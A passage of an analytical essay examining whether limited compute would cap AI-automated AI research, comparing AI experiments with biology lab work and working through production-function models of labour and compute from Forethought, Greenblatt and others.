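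Even so, a company can be short of compute mainly because of customer demand. 量子位 reports that Anthropic raised customers' usage limits for its coding tool and its programming interface as part of the same agreement, so at least some of the new capacity probably went to serving them. Not every developer is short of compute, either. In December 2026, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who suspected that some AI start-ups had committed to more servers than they could use.

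### What very high pay implies

Labs also pay some researchers sums that would make no sense if only chips mattered. *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, a mid-2025 essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia, put the pay of star researchers in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and seemingly in the billions for a few. It argued that talent had become the bottleneck because compute was growing more abundant.

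The abundance did not last, and the hourly price of renting an H100 for a year rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis cited by 量子位. But scarce compute alone doesn't explain the high pay. If compute were a binding constraint in the strict sense, and any competent researcher could do the work, hiring one more would only lengthen the queue for chips, and no lab would pay millions to do that.

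One explanation is that research labour is scarce and labs would progress faster with more of it. Another is that expensive compute makes good judgement more valuable. Research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results correctly, affects how much a lab learns from its compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research compute other than final training runs. A researcher whose decisions made that budget 1% more productive would have been worth $45 million a year. At a lab with a tenth of the budget, the same improvement would have been worth $4.5 million. So a lab that is short of compute might sensibly pay one researcher an extremely high salary and still gain little from hiring a hundred ordinary ones.

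Part of the money buys things other than research. Hiring a rival's leading scientist weakens the rival and brings in knowledge of what it has tried. The $2.7 billion that Google paid covered rights to technology from Shazeer's start-up, Character.AI, and the hiring of some of its staff, not just Shazeer's work.

The pay of ordinary researchers would be a better guide to whether labs are short of researchers in general. If they were, they would raise salaries at every level and hire in large numbers, whereas if they mainly lacked judgement, most of the increase would go to a few people with a strong record. Epoch AI reports that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, a Chinese lab with much less compute. This suggests that high pay isn't limited to top researchers, although salaries in China are generally lower and labs may pay juniors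 well in the hope that some will become top researchers.

In the scenario from Forethought's interviews, the 900-fold workforce was faster than the existing staff but no more skilled. If judgement is the scarce input, AI systems with better research taste than any current employee could help more than the same number of copies of existing staff.

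## How does AI research compare with experiments in biology?

If good judgement is scarce, research might go faster with far more of it. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei tried to work out how much faster, for science in general and in most detail for biology, where experiments are slower than in AI and harder to run in large numbers. Amodei runs Anthropic and used to work as a biologist, so he has experience of both kinds of lab.

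### What more intelligence can buy

Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The copies have no bodies, but they can direct robots and people. To work out what they could achieve, he treats intelligence as what economists call a factor of production, an input like land or labour whose value depends on the other inputs. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots.

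Amodei lists five things that could limit progress once intelligence is plentiful. Cells, animals and machinery work at their own speed, and experiments that build on one another have to happen in order. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where even brilliant theorists cannot choose between their theories without more results from accelerators. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict. Laws and habits slow things down, and physics sets some limits that nobody can break. Amodei expects most of the limits other than physics to loosen eventually, because intelligent systems can look for ways around them, such as testing on cells in a dish instead of live animals.

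He predicts that such AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He estimates that more than half of all progress in the field comes from major discoveries, made about once a year, which are usually new tools for measuring or altering living things. He thinks more talent could raise that rate at least tenfold, partly because the same few people often make several of these discoveries and partly because many could have been made earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes.

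Amodei does not expect instant results because each result can still take a long time even when total output rises sharply. If a cure takes ten rounds of six-month animal experiments, each depending on the one before, it will take five years however clever the researchers are, unless they can manage with fewer rounds. But a hundred times as many researchers could work on a hundred cures in the same five years. This is why Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one, although both would be at least a hundredfold speed-up.

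### What slows a biology lab

Much of the delay in biology experiments comes from waiting for things to grow. Niko McCarty writes in *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to Amodei's essay, that the bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes in ideal conditions, while human cells divide about once a day. Growing one cell into a million takes 20 doublings, or about seven hours for *E. coli* and nearly three weeks for human cells. Almost every experiment in molecular biology depends on cloning, which involves copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into living cells, and takes up to a week. Animal experiments can take months or longer.

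Materials are expensive too. DNA made to order costs about $0.10 per base (one letter of the genetic code). A protein of 1,000 amino acids needs 3,000 bases, which cost $300, so testing a thousand such designs would cost $300,000 for the DNA alone. Labs can run some tests side by side, and robots can already handle hundreds of tissue samples in parallel, according to the news site Transformer. But the Stanford researcher James Zou told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that automation is mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

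Experiments also fail for reasons that nobody thought to record. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose lab took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was ruining one of its projects.

Trials on people are the slowest step. *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (Ruxandra Teslo, 2026) gives the example of osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. A new drug has to reduce fractures, which are fairly rare even among patients at high risk. The final trials therefore enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Across all diseases, about 90% of the drugs that enter trials fail.

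Some of these limits have eased. Sequencing a human genome, meaning reading all its DNA, cost $100 million in 2001 and $700 by 2021, according to US National Human Genome Research Institute figures cited by McCarty. The price of reading DNA is no longer the main obstacle to many projects, but biologists still cannot say what much of the sequence does. Even in *E. coli*, the microbe they have studied most, they do not know the function of hundreds of genes. Making DNA also became about 200 times cheaper after 2000, but that price has not fallen since 2020.

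### Is tenfold too fast or too slow?

Teslo thinks Amodei is too optimistic about clinical trials. Amodei suggested in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that better drugs would shorten them to about a year, but Teslo replies that a drug that is likely to succeed can still need a long trial. Osteoporosis drugs are unusually easy to test on rats, and almost 84% of them pass their final trials, compared with about 58% for all diseases. But the trials are so long and expensive that only two candidates remain in late-stage development.

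The two mean different things by a better drug. Amodei is thinking of drugs with much larger effects, and doubling a drug's effect cuts the number of patients needed in a trial to roughly a quarter. A trial could quickly show that a drug prevented nearly all fractures, but it would take much longer to show that a drug was slightly better than existing treatments, however sure its designers were that it worked. Even with a very effective drug, doctors would still have to wait for slow side effects to appear. So Amodei's forecast for medicine depends on AI finding drugs far more effective than most of today's, and he admits that most current therapies work only modestly.

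AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is another point of dispute. Amodei sees it as proof that AI can far outdo people at important biological problems. Transformer points out that AlphaFold learned from a huge, clean collection of protein structures that took biologists decades to measure, and that no such collection exists for cancer. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, adds that solving protein folding has not sped up drug design much overall. In his economic model, with bottlenecks of typical strength, AI of any intelligence would have to take over about half of human researchers' current tasks before a tenfold speed-up became possible.

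Enthusiasts for superintelligence often make the opposite complaint, that Amodei is too cautious, and Transformer mockingly summarizes their argument. On this view, billions of superhuman researchers with robot labs would design better experiments, need fewer measurements and simulate whatever they could not measure. The claim about simulation is the weakest. McCarty notes that biologists often cannot predict whether a bacterium will make a working protein from a plant gene, and simulating a cell would first require data on such things from real experiments. The claim about better experiments is more convincing. Researchers can even partly choose how fast their cells grow. The salt-marsh bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* doubles every 9.4 minutes, and using it instead of *E. coli* could save time on many experiments.

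The record so far is weak evidence either way. Transformer reported in 2026 that no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market, and Amodei has conceded that AI companies have not yet delivered on their big promises. But his 5-to-10-year timeline starts only when AI as capable as he describes exists, and even a drug that such a system designed this year would still be in trials.

### Where AI experiments resemble biology

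Researchers in both fields test many uncertain ideas, most of which fail, and each test costs money. They screen ideas with cheap tests before trying the survivors on the real target. Early tests cost similar amounts in the two fields, and so do final ones. DNA for one large protein costs $300, which at $2 per GPU-hour would buy more than 600 of the smallest training runs in the LinMix project, but not one of its runs with a billion weights. A final osteoporosis trial costs about as much as Epoch AI's middle-to-high estimates for GPT-4.5's final training run.

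The largest AI runs are also slow. The table shows how many experiments of each kind a team could do in a year if it needed the result of each one before starting the next.

| Experiment | Length | Most in sequence per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning a piece of DNA | Up to a week | About 50 |
| Animal experiment | Months or more | A few |
| Final osteoporosis trial | 3 to 5 years | Less than one |
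| Test on a very small AI model | About a day (illustrative) | About 365 |
| Test on a large AI model | 10 days (illustrative) | About 36 |
| Final run of GPT-4.5 | 90 to 165 days | 2 to 4 |

AI researchers could complete more rounds of experiments in a year than a molecular biologist if they could learn what they need from small models, but they would be about as slow as people who experiment on animals if they could learn only from training runs on the scale of GPT-4.5.

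In both fields, cheaper substitutes for the real test can mislead researchers. Teslo writes that most results in animals do not carry over to people, and a tumour in a dish lacks the organs and blood supply of a body. In AI, small experiments greatly understated the advantage of the Transformer design over the LSTM. AI researchers can at least train a series of increasingly large models and extrapolate from the results, whereas biologists have no series of animals that become steadily more like humans.

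The human body will be much the same in ten years, so a good animal test stays useful, as the rat test for osteoporosis has. But AI models keep growing, so a test that works for today's models may not work for later ones.

### Where they differ

An AI experiment consists of code and data, so a lab can copy it almost exactly and run it again on other chips. Researchers can also record every number inside a neural network while it trains, whereas measuring the contents of a living cell usually kills it. AI researchers still make plenty of mistakes, as Kyutai's failed runs for Moshi show, but they can investigate them without growing a new batch of cells, as biologists may have to.

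With more chips, an AI lab can run more experiments at once or, up to a point, finish a single training run sooner by spreading it over more chips. A second incubator lets a biologist grow twice as many cells, but the cells don't divide any faster.

Progress in AI also makes the next experiment cheaper, which most progress in biology does not. A lab that finds a more efficient training method can use it in most of its later tests, whereas a new cancer drug does not make the next drug cheaper to test. Biologists have to invent cheaper tools separately, and these improve unevenly. The prices of reading and making DNA, for example, have fallen at different rates. Still, the best tools have improved quickly, and the cost of sequencing a genome fell by a factor of about 1.8 a year for two decades.

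An AI lab with money can run more experiments quickly, provided that somebody has chips to rent. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, for example, gave it access to existing capacity. A drug company can pay for more trial sites, but it can't pay to shorten a three-year follow-up to three months. Renting chips helps individual labs more than the field as a whole, because chips rented to one lab are unavailable to others, and new data centres take years to build.

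### A growing backlog

Scientists already have some experience of AI speeding up their thinking but not their experiments. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas et al., 2026), a September study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection.

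Seven hours is about 15% of a 45-hour week, so a fairly small increase in research labour was enough to lengthen many queues. AI may also add to a queue directly by proposing ideas. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman describes two systems that took hours to do the reading, hypothesis refinement and data interpretation that usually take a team weeks or months.

The survey cannot show how much the longer queues hold back science. Codreanu told Gamble (2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*) that his team did not examine the quality of the waiting hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering. A longer backlog matters little if the new hypotheses are worse than those scientists would have tested anyway. If AI can also rank hypotheses well, scientists may learn more from the same number of experiments. The figures are also self-reported, and Hall notes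 that the survey recruited respondents through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

Codreanu expects faster progress in fields where scientists can test an idea entirely on a computer, though he says access to compute and the cost of large simulations still limit these fields. AI research is one of them, and it has also faced limited access to compute. In a 2024 interview, one lab researcher already described a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, and OpenAI expects compute to matter more as agents remove other obstacles.

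Forecasts that divide research into physical and non-physical work can overlook the computing time that AI experiments need. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) includes scenarios for how much AI could speed up different fields. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), reports that output in statistics and computer science roughly doubles with current AI and rises up to 15 or 16 times if AI does every non-physical step. Laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). A training run needs no laboratory work, but it occupies expensive machines for days or months. A forecast that counts such runs as non-physical work leaves out the main limit in dispute for research on large AI models.

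### What changes when labour is abundant

If AI gave a biology lab and an AI lab a thousand times as much research labour but no new equipment, some of the differences between the fields would matter much less. The ability to run tests in parallel would help the AI lab only if it had idle chips, and the ease of buying more chips would be irrelevant because the number would be fixed.

AI research would have an important advantage over biology because it can run entirely in software. AI workers could start, watch and repair training runs without hands, while many biology experiments would still have to wait for people or better robots. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that nobody can yet build anything like a human hand.

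The ability to run smaller experiments that use less computing power would matter most. Extra researchers in an AI lab could write faster code, find more efficient training methods and work out which small tests predict the results of large ones. Each success would free chips for more experiments. The size of these gains depends on how well labour can replace compute, which economists study with formal models, and on whether useful tests must keep growing with the largest models.

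An AI lab would be worse off than a biology lab in one respect, because AI systems that do AI research may need the same chips as the experiments they design. AI biologists run in data centres, so they take no space from the mice or the incubators.

Amodei's forecast that AI could make biology progress ten times as fast allows the number of laboratories to grow. Over 5 to 10 years, his AI systems can order materials, direct robots and help to design new equipment. The strongest claims about AI improving itself through software alone assume that the stock of chips does not grow at all, so his tenfold figure for biology cannot support them, even if experiments in AI are faster than those in biology.

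## How much can more research labour do if compute is fixed?

A lab with a fixed stock of chips can still speed up its research by adding labour, but only to the extent that better thinking makes up for the experiments it lacks the compute to run. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that calculates output from the amounts of the inputs. Here the inputs are research labour, $L$, and experiment compute, $K$, and the output is research effort, $F$. A lab with more research effort improves its algorithms faster.

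### Building the formula

Take a lab where every project has two stages. Researchers spend ten days designing a test and writing its code, and the cluster then spends ten days running it. If the researchers worked twice as fast, a project would take 15 days instead of 20. If they worked infinitely fast, it would still take ten, so research could never go more than twice as fast as it does now. Doubling the chips would also cut the project to 15 days, provided the lab can spread the test across all of them. With both inputs set to 1 at today's level,

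$$\frac{1}{F} = \frac{0.5}{K} + \frac{0.5}{L}$$

Real labs can usually adapt more than this. Researchers with time to spare might find a smaller test that answers the same question, and the ten days of computing would shrink. The constant-elasticity formula covers any degree of flexibility:

$$F = \left[\gamma K^{\rho} + (1-\gamma) L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

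The weight $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute at today's levels, and $1-\gamma$ is the elasticity with respect to labour. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising lab will raise its ratio of compute to staff by $\sigma$%. The two-stage lab has a $\sigma$ of 0.5.

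When $\sigma$ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes. A lab with enough researchers could then do almost without experiments, as if theorists could work out on paper what a training run would show. When $\sigma$ is below 1, they are complements, and each becomes less useful as the other falls behind. At the extreme, with $\sigma$ at zero, extra researchers add nothing unless compute grows in step with them. The dividing line is $\sigma = 1$, where the formula turns into a simple product:

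$$F = K^{\gamma} L^{1-\gamma}$$

Economists call this the Cobb-Douglas function. Its elasticities stay the same even when one input grows much faster than the other, so each doubling of labour multiplies effort by the same factor.

### The ceiling on extra labour

Suppose compute stays at 1 while labour grows without limit. If $\sigma$ is below 1, $\rho$ is negative, so $L^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero and only the compute term remains:

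$$F_{\max} = \gamma^{1/\rho}$$

With equal weights and $\rho = -0.2$ (a $\sigma$ of about 0.83), the ceiling is $0.5^{-5} = 32$, so even an unlimited number of researchers could raise research effort at most 32-fold. With $\sigma = 1$ there is no ceiling. The table shows a lab's research effort as a multiple of today's, assuming equal weights and no new chips.

| σ | ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
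|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |

With ten times the labour, the results differ by less than a factor of two, so observing a modest increase in labour is little help in estimating the ceiling. Forethought concludes that values of $\rho$ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That seems too generous, since the gap between them is already threefold at 1,000 times the labour.

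The ceiling also depends heavily on the weight given to compute. With $\rho = -0.2$, the ceiling is 98 if that weight is 0.4, 32 if it is 0.5, and 13 if it is 0.6. Nobody knows the weight that precisely, so even a perfect estimate of $\sigma$ would leave the ceiling uncertain by a large factor.

Automation could increase research labour a thousandfold or more. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's compute for running models could generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day. AI agents in one set of research tests produced about 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million artificial researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. For a company with 5,000 human researchers, that would be a 4,000-fold increase,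 which at $\sigma = 0.83$ would raise research effort about 13-fold.

The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would cost no more to run than today's models. It also assumes that all of that compute goes to research, leaving none for customers.

### Staff who work four times as fast

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, prefers something close to the version without a ceiling. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he asks what would follow if every employee of an AI company did four hours' work in each hour, including in meetings. His formula is

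$$\text{speed of algorithmic progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{compute}^{0.45}$$

If staff worked four times as fast with the same compute, algorithms would improve about $4^{0.55} \approx 2.15$ times as fast. He attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs. Faster staff would not make training runs larger, so overall progress would be about $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 2.15 + \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.75$ times as fast.

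Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers values of 0.3 and 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible. With those values, the same fourfold increase would make overall progress 1.3 or 2.1 times as fast. The exponent matters more for larger speedups. To double the overall pace, staff would have to work 5.3 times as fast with his preferred exponent, 3.7 times with 0.7 and 21 times with 0.3. He trusts the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold, so it is little use for estimating the effect of millions of AI researchers.

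Forethought's 2024 interviews with five lab researchers offer a rough check on larger increases in labour. The researchers imagined having 900 times as much, and most of their estimates put progress at 2 to 20 times the usual pace. If algorithms account for two thirds of progress, and labour and compute have equal weights, the constant-elasticity formula gives an overall speed-up of 3.5 times at $\sigma = 0.71$, 7 times at 0.83 and 20 times at 1. The estimates are therefore consistent with either a hard ceiling on the speed-up or no ceiling.

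### Davidson's case against a low ceiling

The compute objection to a software intelligence explosion often relies on estimates from other industries. According to Forethought, Epoch AI cited an estimate that the elasticity of substitution ($\sigma$) between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. Epoch argued that a similar value in AI research would make a software-only explosion fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note, calculates that this value would let the pace of progress rise at most about sixfold. Progress would then slow from that peak as good ideas became harder to find.

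Davidson accepts the logic but doubts the numbers, because studies of manufacturing measure what happens when a factory hires more workers, while AI research could also get smarter and faster ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median estimate was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best. If they are right, merely matching the best human researchers would take a lab to the ceiling that the manufacturing figure implies. But eight people's guesses about a hypothetical workforce are weak evidence, and the lab would still need the compute to run those researchers' experiments.

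Studies that follow an economy for longer tend to find higher values of $\sigma$. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that this is because firms eventually invent production methods that suit the inputs they have. A lab that suddenly gained a million AI researchers might waste most of them at first and then reorganise. Davidson thinks fast AI workers could reorganise in days or weeks, but that may be optimistic, since the lab would probably need experiments to find out whether its new way of doing research worked.

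In principle, enough thinking could replace any experiment, because researchers could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. Davidson presents this only as proof that there is no absolute limit to what extra labour can achieve with fixed compute. It wouldn't help with a chip shortage in practice, because AI workers themselves run on chips and would use far more compute to think through the arithmetic than a computer would use to do it directly.

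He gives more weight to two other arguments. One is that the ceilings are implausibly low. He finds it hard to believe that trillions of maximally intelligent researchers could not speed up algorithmic progress tenfold, and somewhat hard to believe they could not manage thirtyfold. They could run smaller tests, stop bad ones early and improve every part of the software. A washing-machine factory has far less to gain from such changes. This argument rests on his judgement, and someone who thinks labs already do most of these things well could accept a low ceiling.

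The other argument is that a lab needs only one good way to improve AI. If experiments on new network designs take too much compute, AI researchers could work on fine-tuning, or on the software that lets a model use tools and check its own work. A shortage of compute stops them only if every approach needs a lot of it. Davidson is probably right that labs would shift towards approaches that need less compute. It is less clear that those approaches would improve AI enough, because a lab could exhaust the gains from improving the software around an existing model.

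Davidson, one of the main critics of the compute objection, concludes that $\rho$ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, despite compute bottlenecks, at 10% to 40%. He defines this as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware.

### Chips or near-frontier experiments

In an online discussion of Davidson's note, one commenter argued that history rules out a low ceiling. Compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, while frontier AI research labour has grown by only three or four. If the two were strong complements, such uneven growth should have left one of them almost worthless, either in 2012 or now.

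Suppose labour and compute have equal weight today and $\sigma$ is 0.71. In 2012 there was 100 million times less compute and about 3,000 times less labour, so the formula implies that doubling the number of researchers then would have sped up progress by only about 1%. That is hard to believe of a period in which a few researchers made large advances. At $\sigma = 0.83$ the gain would have been about 8%, which is still low but less absurd. Davidson found this a persuasive argument against the simple formula, and it moved him further towards values of $\rho$ above −0.2.

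He answered that a different version of the formula survives. What a lab needs may be near-frontier experiments, and their number has not grown nearly as much as compute. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu write this number in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* as

$$E = x \cdot \frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}}$$

Here $K_{\text{research}}$ is experiment compute, $K_{\text{training}}$ is final-run compute, and $x$ measures how far researchers can extrapolate from small trials. If they can learn what they need from runs a thousandth the size of the final one, $x$ is 1,000. A lab with nine times as much compute for experiments as for its final run could then do 9,000 useful experiments, and that number would stay the same if both amounts of compute grew a hundredfold.

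More efficient algorithms do not raise $E$ either, because labs use them to train stronger final models, and the experiments have to keep up with those models. Davidson argues that efficient algorithms let a lab run more experiments on fixed hardware, but this is true only if the experiments can stay at the same level of capability instead of tracking the frontier.

Davidson replies in the note that the near-frontier view "proves too much". Over the previous decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were a bottleneck, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it did not. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as another commenter pointed out, a single lab may have kept its own number of experiments steady by spending more on both experiments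 and final runs. The number of researchers also grew over the same years, which may have made up for a modest fall in experiments.

Davidson estimates that labour grew about a hundredfold in a decade, but only about tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and for newer recruits being less able on average. If near-frontier experiments stayed flat while effective labour grew tenfold, and $\sigma$ is 0.71, the gain from doubling labour would have fallen from 38% to 20%. Experiments would have become more of a constraint, but extra researchers would still be well worth hiring. This fits the labs' hard competition for both staff and chips in 2025 and 2026.

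A thought experiment from the same discussion poses a problem for the near-frontier version. In it, a lab has the same chips as OpenAI, but its staff think ten times more slowly and the best of them is only as good as OpenAI's median employee. This lab would surely make much slower progress. The commenter asked why the gains from better staff should then stop just above the level that human researchers happen to have reached.

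Part of the answer is that the formula is lopsided. At $\sigma = 0.71$, making staff ten times slower would cut research effort about fourfold, while making them ten times faster would raise it only 2.4-fold. It also need not be a coincidence that labour and compute both matter at today's levels, because labs adjust their budgets to keep either from becoming useless. Despite these replies, Davidson considers the argument the strongest one against the near-frontier version. On that view, the slow lab might have almost no use for extra chips, because its staff could not keep up with the ones they had. In practice, it could probably use the extra chips to run every test at a larger scale or to search automatically through thousands of designs.

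The dispute therefore depends mainly on $x$. If AI researchers can learn to predict the behaviour of large models from ever smaller ones, $x$ rises, and a fixed stock of chips yields more useful experiments every year. If $x$ stays constant, near-frontier experiments are a fixed input, and the ceiling applies to them as it would to chips.

### When progress feeds on itself

So far labour has come from outside the formula. In a software intelligence explosion, better algorithms supply more labour, because the same chips can run more AI researchers or more capable ones. Whitfill and Wu describe the loop with two equations. Algorithmic quality, $A$, improves at the rate

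$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

and research labour is

$$L = H + \frac{A K_{\text{inf}}}{c}$$

Here $\theta$ is a constant, $H$ is the number of human researchers, $K_{\text{inf}}$ is the compute for running AI researchers, and $c$ is the compute needed to run one of them at the starting quality of algorithms. The exponent $\lambda$ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. The exponent $\phi$ describes how past progress affects future progress. If it is above 1, proportional improvements get easier to find as algorithms get better, and if it is below 1, they get harder to find.

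With human staff and all compute fixed, growth becomes explosive under these conditions:

| Labour and compute are | σ | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| On the dividing line | 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Complements | Below 1 | φ > 1 |

If labour and compute are substitutes, research can eventually rely almost entirely on AI researchers, and progress depends only on whether their numbers grow fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If the elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ is 1, adding labour still helps, but with a smaller exponent, because compute does not grow with it.

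The condition for complements is much harder to meet. Research effort eventually reaches its ceiling, and better algorithms no longer increase it. Growth can then accelerate only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. But if that were true, a fixed team of human researchers without AI could also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu call "fairly implausible". Cunningham and colleagues report that the equivalent number is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, so steady progress has needed ever more research effort. Studies of software and AI algorithms also found it to be below 1.

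Even without a ceiling, an explosion is not guaranteed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, illustrates this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the number of researchers that the same hardware can run. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each needs only one and a half times as many, the first takes 2 months, the second 1.5, and the number of researchers becomes infinite after eight months. In reality, physical limits would stop the growth before then.

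The outcome depends on the returns to research, $r$, which is the number of times algorithmic quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In Whitfill and Wu's notation, $r = \lambda/(1-\phi)$, and growth accelerates if $r$ is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Ignoring any shortage of compute or data, they calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

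Those estimates come from years in which compute was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers came from extra chips. A rough correction at $\sigma = 1$ is to multiply $r$ by labour's exponent. With Greenblatt's 0.55, the range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes about 0.7 to 1.05, and only the highest estimate still implies acceleration. Compute grew faster than the number of researchers, so the correction may need to be larger. Forethought makes a similar adjustment, from a best guess of about 1 to 4 down to about 0.5 to 2. However, many estimates of $r$ leave out improvements made after pre-training, and including them would raise $r$. Even if there is no hard ceiling, the evidence doesn't settle whether progress would speed up or slow down.

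The total gain is much smaller if there is a ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up research. If the speed of progress is proportional to research effort and $\phi$ is 0, which is close to the average that Chan and colleagues use, then for a given effort growth halves each time algorithmic quality doubles. With a ceiling of 5.7, a lab that received unlimited labour overnight would be back to today's pace once its algorithms had improved about sixfold. That is consistent with Epoch AI's claim that an explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold, though Davidson could not identify the source of that figure.

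With a ceiling of 32, the lab would be back to today's pace after a 32-fold improvement. If algorithmic efficiency now rises about tenfold a year, the lab would reach that point in about five months, and the total improvement after a year would be roughly 75-fold. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 1.4, the average in the same estimates, would increase the total to about 300-fold. Both figures are well above today's tenfold but far short of the 100,000-fold growth in Davidson's definition. An explosion as he defines it would therefore need a ceiling much higher than 32, or one that rises as algorithms improve.

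The ceiling rises if more efficient algorithms allow a larger number of useful experiments. Labour, the number of experiments and research effort then all grow in proportion to $A$, whatever the value of $\sigma$. The condition for explosive growth becomes $\phi + \lambda > 1$, the same as if labour and compute were substitutes. But if experiments must keep pace with the frontier and $x$ does not improve, their number stays fixed, and explosive growth again requires $\phi > 1$ when labour and compute are complements. Whether small experiments remain informative can therefore matter more than the exact value of $\sigma$.

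Labour could still achieve a great deal without an explosion. In one example from Forethought, $r$ is 0.7 and AI software doubles in quality during the first month after full automation. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software still improves about 30-fold in a bit less than a year. Acceleration can also be temporary. Whitfill and Wu's conditions describe the long run, while Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress is speeding itself up at a given moment. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They estimate that a one-point gain on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to accelerate on its own, and that each point has raised it by about 9% since the launch of coding agents. If labour and compute are complements, the productivity increase per point could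 exceed 15% for a few years and then fall back as compute for experiments ran short.

This makes forecasts that leave out experiments hard to interpret. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of its simulations, but its model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. Adding a limit on experiments would lower that share by an amount that depends on $\sigma$ and $x$.

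### Experiments that have to wait for one another

In the constant-elasticity formula, doubling compute doubles every ceiling. However, some delays do not keep shrinking as compute grows. The two-stage lab could halve the length of a test by using twice as many chips, but only up to a point. Extra chips can process more text in each training step, but the steps must still run in order because each starts from the result of the one before.

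The faster researchers work, the more the time spent waiting for experiments to finish limits their progress. Suppose a test takes ten days to run and researchers need five more to interpret it and prepare the next. They can complete about 24 rounds a year. AI researchers who did those five days of work instantly would complete about 36, only 50% more, however many of them there were.

Testing several possibilities at once can shorten a chain of experiments. If a design involves ten yes-or-no choices, each of which depends on the earlier ones, a lab can settle them in ten rounds of two tests. It could also finish in five rounds by testing four combinations at a time, which takes the same 20 tests in total. Finishing in two rounds would take 32 tests at a time, and finishing in one would take all 1,024 combinations at once. The first time savings therefore need few extra chips, but further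 savings need rapidly more. The method also works only if researchers can list the later options in advance, and surprising results often lead them to options they hadn't thought of.

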